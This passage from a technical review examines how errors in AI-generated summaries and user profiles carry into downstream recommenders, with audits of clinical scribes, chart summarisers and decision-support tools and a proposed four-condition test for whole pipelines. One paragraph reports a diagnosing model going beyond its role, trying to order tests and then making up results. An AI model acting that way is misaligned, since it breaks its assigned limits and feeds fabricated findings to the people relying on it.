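Another prompt, Summarize-User, had the model describe the user before ranking, with the full history still in context. This raised the score from 0.439 to 0.467 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.432 to 0.453 for gpt-4o-mini, but lowered it from 0.389 to 0.372 for Nova Lite. The two prompts summarise different things, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a description added to the history can't remove information the way a replacement can.

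Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo tested user profiles more directly, with gpt-5-mini and purchase histories from four Amazon categories. One version used the history to rank ten items in a single call. The other first condensed the history into a statement of what the user was looking for, then used that statement to rank them. For 400 randomly chosen users, the profile lowered nDCG@10 from 0.720 to 0.716. For 400 users with unusually varied histories, it raised the score from 0.632 to 0.637. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the extra call increased the cost by about half.

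Sabouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of LLMs in Temporal User Profiling for Recommendation*, found a clearer benefit. GPT-4o-mini wrote one profile of each user's recent interests and another of their lasting ones, and a trained model combined the two profiles' embeddings to rank items. On Amazon film and television data, Recall@10, the share of a user's later choices that appear in the top ten, was 0.0132. This was 17 per cent higher than the 0.0113 for a baseline that averaged the embeddings of the items in each user's history.

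Part of the gain came from separating recent interests from lasting ones, which doesn't require a language model. A version that separated them using only item embeddings scored 0.0118, and the written profiles scored 12 per cent higher. For video games, the embedding version scored 0.0693 and the written profiles 0.0665.

A single general profile did worse than no profile. On the film data, its Recall@20 was 0.0178, compared with 0.0199 for averaged embeddings without a profile and 0.0223 for the two profiles together. A general profile probably blurs new interests into old ones, distorting their timing. The same summariser can therefore help or harm the ranking, depending on what it is prompted to keep separate.

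### What EchoTrace found in the profiles

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, examined three systems that use generated content at different points:

| System | What the language model generates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-Item Aug | Guesses about which of two new items a user would prefer, which the system adds to its training data | GPT-4o |
| LLMRec | User and item profiles, which the system converts into embeddings | GPT-4o |
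| A-LLMRec | The ranked list itself | OPT-6.7B |

They ran all three on MovieLens-1M (5,400 users and 3,693 films), Amazon Books (34,375 users and 25,882 books) and Yelp (12,025 users and 11,233 businesses).

LLMRec's profiles include guesses about who the user is. MovieLens records each user's occupation, age and gender, so Park and colleagues could check those guesses. With G as the set of generated attributes and T as the true ones, the error rate is

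1 − |G ∩ T| / |G|

It was 93.16 per cent for occupation, 73.68 per cent for age and 25.35 per cent for gender. GPT-4o described many users as film critics, an occupation that isn't among the dataset's options.

These figures measure only wrong guesses, but even a correct guess about someone's job would usually be a fabrication, because a list of films seldom reveals it. MovieLens has 21 occupation categories, and picking one at random would be wrong about 95 per cent of the time. About 28 per cent of the users in the full dataset are women, so answering "male" every time would be wrong about as often as GPT-4o was. The profiles therefore contained almost no information about occupation and little about gender, but presented both as facts.

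The team also generated each profile twice from the same history. On MovieLens, the stated age differed between the two versions in 21 per cent of cases, the disliked genre in 14 per cent and the liked genre in 4 per cent. Dislikes were also less stable than likes on the other two datasets. A history of choices contains less evidence about what someone avoids, so the dislikes in a profile involve more guesswork.

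### What reached the ranked lists

A-LLMRec sometimes recommended items that don't exist. These accounted for 4.07 per cent of 104,540 recommendations on MovieLens, 7.40 per cent of 440,917 on Amazon Books and 13.14 per cent of 52,027 on Yelp, where one was a business called "BistroChili's". Park and colleagues counted nonexistent items only for A-LLMRec, because the other two systems use the language model only to prepare data and rank items with a conventional model.

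The invented items therefore didn't come from LLMRec's false profiles. The two sets of figures come from different systems, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a propagation rate. To find out whether "film critic" affects the recommendations, an experimenter would have to delete it from the profile and rank the films again. A-LLMRec's language model is also a small one from 2022, so its rate of invention is a poor guide to current models.

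On all three datasets, LLMRec and Cold-Item Aug recommended items that were more popular than the ones users chose. Conventional recommenders also tend to favour popular items, so the gap alone doesn't show how much the generated content contributed. A-LLMRec's popularity gap was close to zero or slightly negative. Park and colleagues suggest that its invented items may have made the lists look more diverse, so a system can score better on a measure of exposure by recommending items that nobody can buy.

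### When recommendations return as training data

A recommender's output influences what people choose, and those choices become the data for its next round of training. An error can return through this loop, much as AI-written notes can build up in a patient's record and influence later summaries. Park and colleagues simulated the loop in four steps:

1. Train the system on the earlier part of the data, and divide the remaining time into five equal periods.
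2. In each period, recommend to every active user as many items as that user really chose in the period.
3. Add the recommendations to the user's history as if the user had chosen them.
4. Retrain the system on the enlarged history and move to the next period.

In the main version, users accept every recommendation, which Park and colleagues describe as a stress test and not a realistic forecast.

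The popularity gap generally widened over the five periods. Profile errors persisted but hardly grew. The error rate for occupation stayed above 93 per cent, and the share of users described as male on MovieLens rose only from 85.9 to 86.8 per cent. Recall for A-LLMRec on the same dataset fell by up to 6.2 per cent between the first and last periods.

A-LLMRec's users also split into two groups, and the distance between the groups' centres in the embedding space rose from 3.73 to 9.29. The team formed the groups from the final embeddings and traced them backwards, which tends to make the groups look furthest apart at the end. But LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed much weaker separation or none under the same procedure, so the method probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The two groups had similar tastes in film genres and received similarly popular recommendations, so it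 isn't clear what the split represents.

The team tested whether A-LLMRec was relying on its own earlier output by checking which item in each user's history received the most attention from the language model. For 86 to 92 per cent of users, the system had recommended that item and added it to the history itself. Such items make up a growing part of the history, so a high share doesn't prove that the model gives them extra weight.

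In another version, half of the added items were ones the users had actually chosen. The share of users whose most-attended item came from the system fell to between 45 and 65 per cent, and A-LLMRec's recall on MovieLens rose by 23.7 per cent over the five periods instead of falling. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the system received new information about its users in every round. The biases and invented content remained, though generally at lower levels.

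## Audits of clinical tools in use

Most audits of AI tools in clinics and hospitals measure component error by counting mistakes in generated notes or chart summaries. A few also look at the advice an AI system gave based on a note and what the clinician did with that advice.

### Errors in one note out of three

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations: 57 recorded UK consultations between clinicians and actors, 45 US outpatient encounters, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. None of the consultations came from live care, and no scribe had access to a patient's record. One product wrote two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565.

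The team used language models to find and check the errors. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of these with the full note and transcript, and were told to reject it if they could reasonably defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed errors in 177 notes, or 31.3 per cent of the notes.

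Some of the 618 findings are duplicates, because different searches could turn up the same mistake. There were between about 265 and 529 distinct errors, depending on how the team grouped the findings. The table shows the six largest groups of findings.

| Kind of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, but the note records an aspirin allergy |
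| Invented name or sex | 93 | The note calls a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | The note has the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Vague times turned into dates | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a calendar date |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | A telephone consultation has examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing that reception still has to arrange appears as completed |

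Several of these errors could easily mislead a recommender. The patient with the invented aspirin allergy had chest pain, and aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack. A recommender that relied on the note would advise against it. If a note records a planned heart tracing as completed, nothing in the note would prompt a recommender to suggest one, and the patient may never have the test.

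A scribe connected to a hospital's records would probably not need to guess a patient's name or sex, and could work out dates from the appointment. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 per cent. The three products had rates of 21.3, 40.4 and 42.3 per cent, but these figures don't show which product is best, because the one with the lowest rate worked from a written transcript and the other two worked from audio.

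### How the review instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the result depended on how strict they were. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors. They used the same evidence and settings, but now instructed the model to keep any possible error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

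| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of accepted errors from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The lenient review kept all 134 errors that the full panel had accepted in this sample and added 889 more, so the two reviews differed only in their threshold for accepting an error.

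Two clinicians, working separately and without knowing the panel's verdicts, reviewed small samples of the findings. One upheld 20 of 21 errors the panel had accepted, and the other upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important but then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. This suggests that 31.3 per cent is a low estimate. However, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they reviewed, so the exercise can't show whether they would have recognised a false finding.

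Strictness also affects which kinds of error an audit reports. The panel accepted 32.2 per cent of the possible errors in doses and measurements, but only 6.1 per cent of the possible omissions and 4.5 per cent of the possible cases of a plan or possibility being presented as settled. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Under a strict instruction, reviewers usually reject possible errors that depend on such judgements.

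In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That is reasonable if the recommender reads the whole note. But if the software takes allergies only from the allergy field, the recommendation will not account for an allergy mentioned only under "history". Whether a fact counts as omitted can therefore depend on which part of the note reaches the recommender.

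### Comparing the other audits

Omissions made up 23.1 per cent of the findings in the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, compared with 54 to 86 per cent in the earlier audits they use for comparison. Different products probably explain part of this gap, since two products in one of the earlier audits differed by 29 percentage points under the same reviewers. But the gap nearly disappears in the only comparison that uses the same unit, the share of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 per cent of notes, and physicians in another study reported them in 18 per cent of the 356 AI-drafted notes of their own that they checked.

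The unit of measurement matters just as much for fabrications. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from notes generated by 18 versions of a note-writing system. Fabrications appeared in 1.47 per cent of the note sentences, and the notes omitted 3.45 per cent of the transcript sentences. Most of the team worked for Tortus AI, a company in the field.

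The fabrication rate of 1.47 per cent is per sentence of the note, so it is not directly comparable with the scribe audit's figure of one note in three. If a note has 25 sentences and each has an independent 1.47 per cent chance of containing a fabrication, the chance of at least one in the note is 1 − 0.9853²⁵, or 31 per cent. This is close to the scribe audit's figure only by coincidence, because that audit counted other errors too, and the result would be lower if fabrications clustered in a few notes. The omission rate of 3.45 per cent is per sentence of the consultation. A consultation with 200 sentences would lose about seven of them, while the 25-sentence note would contain 0.4 fabricated sentences on average. Dividing 3.45 by 1.47 therefore greatly understates how far omissions outnumber fabrications in a typical note.

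In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits. Doctors found a fabrication in 42 summaries, an omission in 47 and a contradiction of the original note in 10. The test itself caused some of the fabrications, because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes and GPT-4 filled in the gaps. This accounted for 15 of the 48 cases of fabrication that the team classified.

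Williams and colleagues also had a doctor rate the possible harm of each error from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. In one of these, GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The doctor rated each error separately, as part of a document that a person would read. Another summary left out a concern about a paracetamol overdose, so a recommender working from that summary would have no reason to suggest the blood test that such a concern calls for. The study used a 2023 model, so its error rates are probably too high for current tools.

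Kahl and colleagues, whose report of a misstated heart-valve diagnosis appeared earlier, collected feedback from ten physicians who commented on 147 summaries while trying out Epic's chart-review tool. The team counted 46 instances of missing information and five of fabricated or wrong information. One summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it condensed.

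User comments can't provide an error rate, because physicians can only comment on mistakes they notice. Omissions are harder to notice, so the real difference may be even larger. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, which limited how many notes it could summarise. Comments about such technical limits formed a separate category, with 27 instances. Later models can take in much more text, but a larger limit wouldn't have prevented the omission of the transplant assessment, because the tool had already received that note.

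A more recent evaluation suggests that coverage is still a problem. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study of another Epic tool in a group of seven hospitals. The tool's summaries drew on an average of 5.8 per cent of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other heavily, so leaving out a note doesn't necessarily mean losing information, but a fact recorded only once could easily be in a note the tool never used.

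An automated detector flagged 11.79 per cent of the 40,452 statements in 671 of the summaries as fabricated, or about seven per summary. In a check of five summaries, the detector had agreed with physicians on about 97 per cent of statements. If it was equally accurate on the rest, its mistakes could account for at most about three of the 11.79 percentage points. But five summaries is a very small sample, and the review instruction in the scribe audit shows how much a different definition of "fabricated" could change the result.

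When the hospitals used the tool to regenerate a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the original in only 37.9 per cent of 385 pairs. A recommender could therefore receive different information about the same patient depending on when someone generated the summary.

**Confused timelines.** Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had GPT-4o write the sentence that usually opens an emergency physician's note, giving the patient's background and the reason for the visit. In early tests, the model often described events from a previous admission as part of the current visit. This error could be dangerous in a two-stage pipeline, because if the summary presents last year's heart attack as today's, a recommender may propose emergency treatment for it.

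The team largely changed its approach after seeing this. It added to the prompt three sentences that physicians had written for similar cases, then compared the AI's sentences with what physicians had written for 99 visits. Emergency physicians who didn't know which sentences were the AI's rated them higher for accuracy, at 4.18 out of 5 against 3.40 for the physicians' sentences. They preferred the AI version in 50 cases and the physician's in 38.

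The comparison somewhat favours the AI. The reviewers judged both sentences against a packet of earlier notes, which was also the model's source. The physicians had met the patients, so a true detail that a patient told them at the bedside could look like a mistake. But summaries written by people also contain errors, so an audit without a human comparison can't show whether an AI tool has made a pipeline less reliable.

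### Facts that never reach the summariser

A fact missing from an AI scribe's note counts as an omission only if the scribe received it. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared notes drafted from transcripts of 3,000 real primary-care visits in the US with reference notes from the patients' records. The best drafts from their two standard prompts contained 45.9 per cent of the facts in the reference notes. A language model then read the transcripts and classified the reason each fact was missing.

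| Reason | Share of missing facts |
|---|---|
| Only the patient's chart contained it | 32.9% |
| The clinician saw or measured it but never said it aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the summariser dropped it | 14.9% |
| The speakers implied it or referred to it vaguely | 11.2% |
| The clinician used an everyday term for something specific | 2.6% |
| The speech recognition got a word or number wrong | 0.8% |
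| Other | 5.6% |

The summariser simply omitted only about 15 per cent of the missing facts. Nearly two-thirds were never in the transcript, so even a perfect summary of it would have lacked them. By the data processing inequality, a recommender that reads only the note can't recover them either; it needs the chart or an answer from the clinician. The exact percentages depend on the language model's classification, and nobody reports with certainty why a fact was never spoken, but the distinction between a missing source and a poor summary matters when deciding which part of a system to fix.

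Cohen and colleagues tested whether the system could fill the gaps by asking questions. It drafted an output, asked a question of up to 20 words, received an answer of up to five words, and revised the draft. They did this for the note, the diagnostic codes that a clinic uses for billing and records, and the list of orders for drugs, tests and follow-up appointments.

With up to five questions per visit, the share of facts in the notes from real visits rose from 46.9 to 48.8 per cent. The team had estimated that a clinician could supply about 47 per cent of the missing facts, which would raise completeness by roughly 25 percentage points, so the questions recovered less than a tenth of what was available. This may be partly because the system could stop early. It asked 9,088 questions about notes, or about one per visit in each run if every run covered all 3,000 visits.

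The questions helped more with the codes, raising F1 from 31.4 to 44.3 on a scale of 100. A single diagnosis can change several codes or make one of them specific enough to be correct. However, the answers came from a language model that had access to the reference codes, so a busy doctor's answers would probably help less.

About 9 per cent of the questions made the output worse. In many of these cases, the system asked for information it already had, received an answer that added nothing, and introduced a mistake while rewriting the text. Asking for more information can therefore introduce errors unless the system leaves the draft unchanged when the answer adds nothing.

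The study shows that gaps in a transcript affect notes, codes and orders. It tests the three as separate tasks, so it doesn't measure how often a fact missing from a note causes a wrong order. An audit has to follow the same case through both stages to measure that.

### From a clinician's note to AI advice

An audit in Kenya comes closer to doing so, although clinicians wrote the first-stage text. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined AI Consult at 16 clinics run by Penda Health. The clinicians were mainly clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians. They wrote a note, pressed a button, and received advice from GPT-4o based on the information recorded for that visit. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these records.

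The panel had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' original notes, or 37 per cent. The most common were unsuitable medicines and important diagnoses that the clinician hadn't considered. GPT-4o's advice contained fabricated or inaccurate information in 50 cases (3.4 per cent) and a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8 per cent). Some fabrications came from misread shorthand, such as "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition" and the model read as "female genital circumcision".

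GPT-4o often recognised problems in the notes. Its advice helped clinicians fully or partly reduce a risk in 118 cases. In another 362, the panel considered its advice helpful but the clinician kept to the risky plan. Together, these cases make up 88 per cent of the notes with a safety concern. The rate is probably this high because of the kind of error involved. If a note records a simple cold and a prescription for antibiotics, a model can use its medical knowledge to identify the mismatch, but it can't detect a penicillin allergy that the clinician never wrote down.

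The audit couldn't count errors of that second kind, because the panel also worked from the written records. The panel judged the advice mainly against the note rather than the patient's actual condition, so the 7.8 per cent rate of harmful advice is not an end-to-end error rate.

Some of the harmful advice came from errors in the notes. The panel classed 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations as major concerns. On a second look, the team found that most of these were failures to object, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's note, rather than new harmful suggestions. In pipeline terms, the error had passed through the recommender. The team also found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had contributed ten of them.

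### What clinicians did with the advice

In 917 of the 1,469 cases (62 per cent), the clinician made no changes to the documentation in response to GPT-4o. The panel had identified no safety concern in most of the original notes, and leaving a good note alone is usually the right decision, so this figure is not the share of errors that clinicians failed to correct.

Harmful advice appeared fully in the final record in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in another 42, or 58 per cent in total. Agweyu and colleagues compare this with 22 per cent for beneficial advice and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful recommendations.

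The two percentages measure different things. The 22 per cent seems to be the 118 reduced risks as a share of all the notes with a safety concern. Counting only the cases with helpful advice gives about 25 per cent. More importantly, beneficial advice counted only if a clinician changed something, whereas harmful advice that endorsed the original plan could appear in the final record without any change. If much of the harmful advice was of this kind, the 58 per cent may partly reflect clinicians' tendency to leave their notes as they are, which would also explain why they ignored so much good advice.

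The clinics' follow-up found no patients harmed by the 115 recommendations. A later randomised trial of AI Consult was a better test of outcomes because it had a comparison group. ReachMD reports that the trial covered more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, and that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI support and 2.0 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

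The trial report, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), also describes a panel's review of 1,000 responses in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. The panel judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in 57.3 per cent, and the panel considered their decisions unjustified in 71.6 per cent. Clinicians who review a tool's advice can therefore block good recommendations as well as bad ones. This may be one reason the trial found neither clear harm nor clear benefit to patients.

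### Do people catch a summariser's mistakes?

In Kenya, the clinician decided after receiving the recommendation. A clinician can also check the summary before it reaches a recommender, and hospitals often rely on this check when a doctor signs an AI-drafted note. Unlike a second language model, a doctor who has just examined the patient can often recognise a false statement without the source.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents prepared from a standard template or drafted by a language model, and analysed 117 cases. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

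The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. The numbers are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A doctor who was there is likely to notice an invented event, but may read the intended meaning into a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it appears where a medical term is expected. The next reader, whether a family doctor or a language model, has only the expanded words and would take them literally.

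Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. Most of the mistakes doctors missed were therefore probably minor, and a doctor in a hurry might reasonably have left some of them. But doctors changed 83 per cent of the drafts and still left 20 of the 44 errors in place, so frequent editing did not guarantee a correct document.

Editing seems to improve AI drafts overall. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked 17 physicians in Kyoto to write documents for six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote the documents themselves. In most categories of quality, the edited drafts scored higher than the documents physicians wrote alone, and the unedited drafts scored lowest. The hospital had chosen a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for its speed, so the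 drafts left editors a lot to improve.

A Korean study found that editing can also remove useful information. JUCM reports that six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes for 50 cases. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the drafts and 4.03 for notes the physicians wrote by hand. The physicians may have cut details they considered unimportant. That could improve the notes for a human reader, but a recommender might later need one of those details.

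A hospital cannot determine from these results how often a clinician would notice a missing allergy. The children's hospital figures cover only statements that the model added or altered, and quality ratings combine many kinds of error in one score. A better test would be to plant known omissions, fabrications and distortions in summaries, give clinicians a normal amount of time, and record both what they corrected and what they prescribed. Letting half of the clinicians keep the chart open beside the summary would show how much access to the source helps.

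A human check is also likely to help less with chart summaries than with visit notes. A doctor reading a summary of ten years of records usually wasn't present for most of what it describes, so the doctor would have to open the original notes to catch an error, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. In the survey at the seven hospitals with the Epic tool, 45.9 per cent of clinicians were comfortable relying on its summaries with little verification.

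### Regulation of summaries and advice

Kahl and colleagues state that the physician is responsible for verifying a summary and would be liable for acting on a mistake in it. This makes the human check the main safeguard, although the evidence from the children's hospital suggests that it works much better for some errors than others. Regulators can also require evidence from the companies that make the tools, but the legal tests for requiring it focus on a product's intended purpose.

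In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A two-stage pipeline might present a summary as that basis, but this would serve the condition's purpose only if the clinician could also trace the summary back to the chart.

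UK law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A tool that only transcribes speech can therefore have a different legal status from one that proposes treatment, even if a hospital passes the first tool's text to the second. Neither country's test for what counts as a device depends on how accurate a recommender is when its input comes from another company's summariser. The two stages are easiest to assess together when one company sells them as a single product. When a hospital connects two products itself, each maker may have evidence only for its own product.

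The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has a trial scheme in which companies test AI tools under supervision. Fox and colleagues cite a finding from the scheme that a language model evaluating synthetic radiology reports confused omissions with unsupported statements, which radiologists treated as separate problems. A company that relied on this kind of evaluator could report a low error rate without having measured omissions properly.

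Testing before release is not enough, because companies often update their models afterwards. An update to the summariser can change the recommender's error rate even if the recommender stays the same. Agweyu and colleagues argue that monitoring after deployment should be standard, but doubt that developers and clinics will do the extra work unless regulators require it.

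## How to measure the error of the whole pipeline

Choosing the model that tests best at each stage may not produce the most accurate pipeline. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, built a pipeline this way to diagnose patients with abdominal pain. Of the 25 other pipelines they tested, 23 made more accurate diagnoses.

### A pipeline of the best parts

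The study used 2,400 real cases of appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation and diverticulitis from one American hospital. Bedi and colleagues used 20 cases to write prompts and 1,190 to choose the models, and kept 1,190 for the final test. They divided the work into three tasks: requesting examinations, blood tests and scans; labelling each blood result as high, normal or low; and ranking the possible diagnoses. None of the models wrote a summary, but the diagnosing model depended on information from an earlier model, as a recommender depends on a summary.

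Eight models each did all three tasks alone on the cases used to choose models. GPT-4o scored best at requesting tests, GPT-4.1 at labelling results (85.4 per cent correct) and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis (78.0 per cent). In the final test, a pipeline of these three diagnosed 67.7 per cent of cases correctly. The best pipeline, in which Gemini Flash requested the tests and labelled the results and GPT-4o made the diagnosis, reached 77.4 per cent. The best single model reached 75.6 per cent.

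Much of the problem was the score for requesting tests:

score = coverage / average number of tests per patient

Coverage is the share of guideline-recommended kinds of test that the model requested. In the pipeline of winners, GPT-4o had coverage of 0.46 with 3.6 tests, for a score of 0.13. In the best pipeline, Gemini Flash had coverage of 0.71 with 6.5 tests, but a lower score of 0.11. A model could therefore raise its score by stopping early. Bedi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by requiring coverage above 0.5. GPT-4o met that requirement when it worked alone, with 0.64, but not when it gathered information for another model. Across all 34 systems in the final test, the correlation between this score and diagnostic accuracy was practically zero (−0.057).

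Gemini Flash's diagnosis score came from cases where it chose its own tests. With GPT-4o's shorter list, it often tried to order more, which its role didn't allow, and then made up the results. It did this in 165 of the 1,190 cases, while the best pipeline made up results in five. The best pipeline correctly diagnosed 174 cases that the pipeline of winners did not. The pipeline of winners had made up results in 81 of these and gathered too little information in another 63.

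Bedi and colleagues suggest that models from different families communicate poorly. Pipelines with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for most of those that used one model throughout. But four of the six pipelines with three different models also used GPT-4o to request tests, so the lower accuracy could come from poor communication or from GPT-4o's test requests.

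In their full results, replacing only GPT-4o in the pipeline of winners raised accuracy from 67.7 to 73.2 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to 72.8 per cent with Llama 3.3, although both new pipelines still mixed three models. Replacing only the diagnosing model raised it to 70.6 per cent with Claude and 71.9 per cent with Llama. All seven pipelines in which GPT-4o requested the tests were less accurate than any of the 14 in which a Gemini, Claude or Llama model did. The badly chosen score therefore probably reduced accuracy more than mixing model families did, though pairing GPT-4o with Gemini Flash reduced it further.

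### Improvements that harm the whole

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied the same problem in an older system, a program that wrote captions for photographs. One part listed the objects and activities in the picture, another turned the list into possible sentences without access to the picture, and a third chose the best sentence. The team paid online workers to correct the output of one part at a time, then ran the rest of the program on the corrected version. Other workers rated the captions for 1,000 photographs.

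| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Possible sentences | 59.3% |
| Choice of sentence | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the choice of sentence helped more than improving the list, which the program's designers had expected to help most. Some corrections made captions worse. The list for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses wrongly included "computer". After workers removed the word, the sentence-writing component treated that combination as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions slightly, to 57.1 per cent.

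Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call a change a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model better on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after developers retrain the later model. Their main example is a system for self-driving cars. It estimates distance from disparity, the sideways shift of an object between the images from two cameras. If z is the distance, d is the disparity in pixels and C is a constant that depends on the cameras, then

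z = C / d

Suppose C is 400. An object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If the model underestimates each disparity by one pixel, it places the near object at 10.3 metres and the far one at 44.4. The same pixel error causes a distance error of about 0.3 metres for the near object and more than 4 metres for the far one.

Wu and colleagues compared a model trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in disparity, and scored both by disparity. The disparity-trained model had the lower average error (1.21 against 1.28), but it was more accurate only within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32). Beyond that, its error was higher (1.20 against about 1.1). Most cars in the data were fairly far away, so the car detector did worse with the disparity-trained model's estimates. Its average precision, a detection score out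 of 100, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 with one design and from 33.6 to 32.8 with another. A summariser's score could likewise improve while the recommendations got worse, if the score counted every fact equally.

Sometimes the later model has the information it needs but can't use it well. Wu and colleagues tested pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where the disparity-trained distance model was more accurate, yet switching to that model lowered one detector's score from 34.4 to 27.6. When they removed distant pedestrians from that detector's training data, the same switch raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. The distance estimates for those pedestrians had been too noisy to learn from.

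Errors in different parts can also cancel out. Suppose a summariser tends to overstate breathlessness by one grade, and a developer has adjusted the recommender's prompt so that "severe" counts as "moderate". If a new summariser reports "severe" correctly, the recommender will suggest too little treatment for the sickest patients. Only a test of the whole pipeline would reveal this.

### The four-condition test

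To measure the effect of a summary's errors on recommendations, a developer can run the same recommender on the same cases with four different inputs:

1. **The source**, such as the full chart.
2. **The model's summary**, exactly as the pipeline would pass it on.
3. **A corrected summary**, in which a person with the source has repaired the omissions, fabrications and distortions.
4. **A summary with a planted error**, made by adding one known mistake to the corrected summary.

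The corrected summary stands in for the output of a better summariser that nobody has built yet, as the workers' corrections did in the caption study. The person making the corrections should list the facts that the decision needs before reading the summary, because a fluent summary makes gaps easy to miss. They should also keep to roughly the original length and style. Without a length limit, they could paste in most of the chart, and the test would no longer measure the effect of a better summary.

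If e is the recommender's error rate with each input, the differences isolate separate effects:

| Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| e(summary) − e(source) | The net effect of summarising |
| e(summary) − e(corrected) | The harm from mistakes in the summary |
| e(corrected) − e(source) | The effect of a shorter text without those mistakes |
| e(planted) − e(corrected) | The recommender's sensitivity to one kind of mistake |

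The net effect is the sum of the next two differences:

e(summary) − e(source) = [e(summary) − e(corrected)] + [e(corrected) − e(source)]

Suppose a developer tests the pipeline on 100 invented charts. The recommender is wrong on 6 when it reads the full chart, 9 when it reads the model's summary, 4 when it reads a corrected summary, and 34 when the corrected summary is missing one important fact. Summarising adds three errors overall, because mistakes in the summaries add five and the shorter text prevents two. A better summariser could therefore make the pipeline more accurate than giving the recommender the full chart. Removing the important fact adds 30 errors, so the recommender rarely makes up for a missing fact.

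The developer should plant errors typical of those the summariser makes, and should test omissions, fabrications and distortions separately, because a recommender that rejects an impossible examination may still fail to notice that an allergy is missing.

### Why 100 cases aren't enough

The change from 6 errors to 9 hides a larger number of changed recommendations. Suppose the results for the individual charts are as follows:

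| | Right with the summary | Wrong with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the source** | 87 | 7 |
| **Wrong with the source** | 4 | 2 |

Summarising made seven correct recommendations wrong and corrected four wrong ones, a net loss of three. The net loss would be the same if it had made three wrong and corrected none, or made nine wrong and corrected six, but those pipelines would need very different work. The seven new errors are the most useful cases to examine, because in each one the recommender was right when given the source and wrong when given the summary. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the best pipeline got 116 more diagnoses right than the pipeline of winners. It was right in 174 cases where the pipeline of winners was wrong, so the pipeline of winners must have been right in about 58 cases where the best one was wrong.

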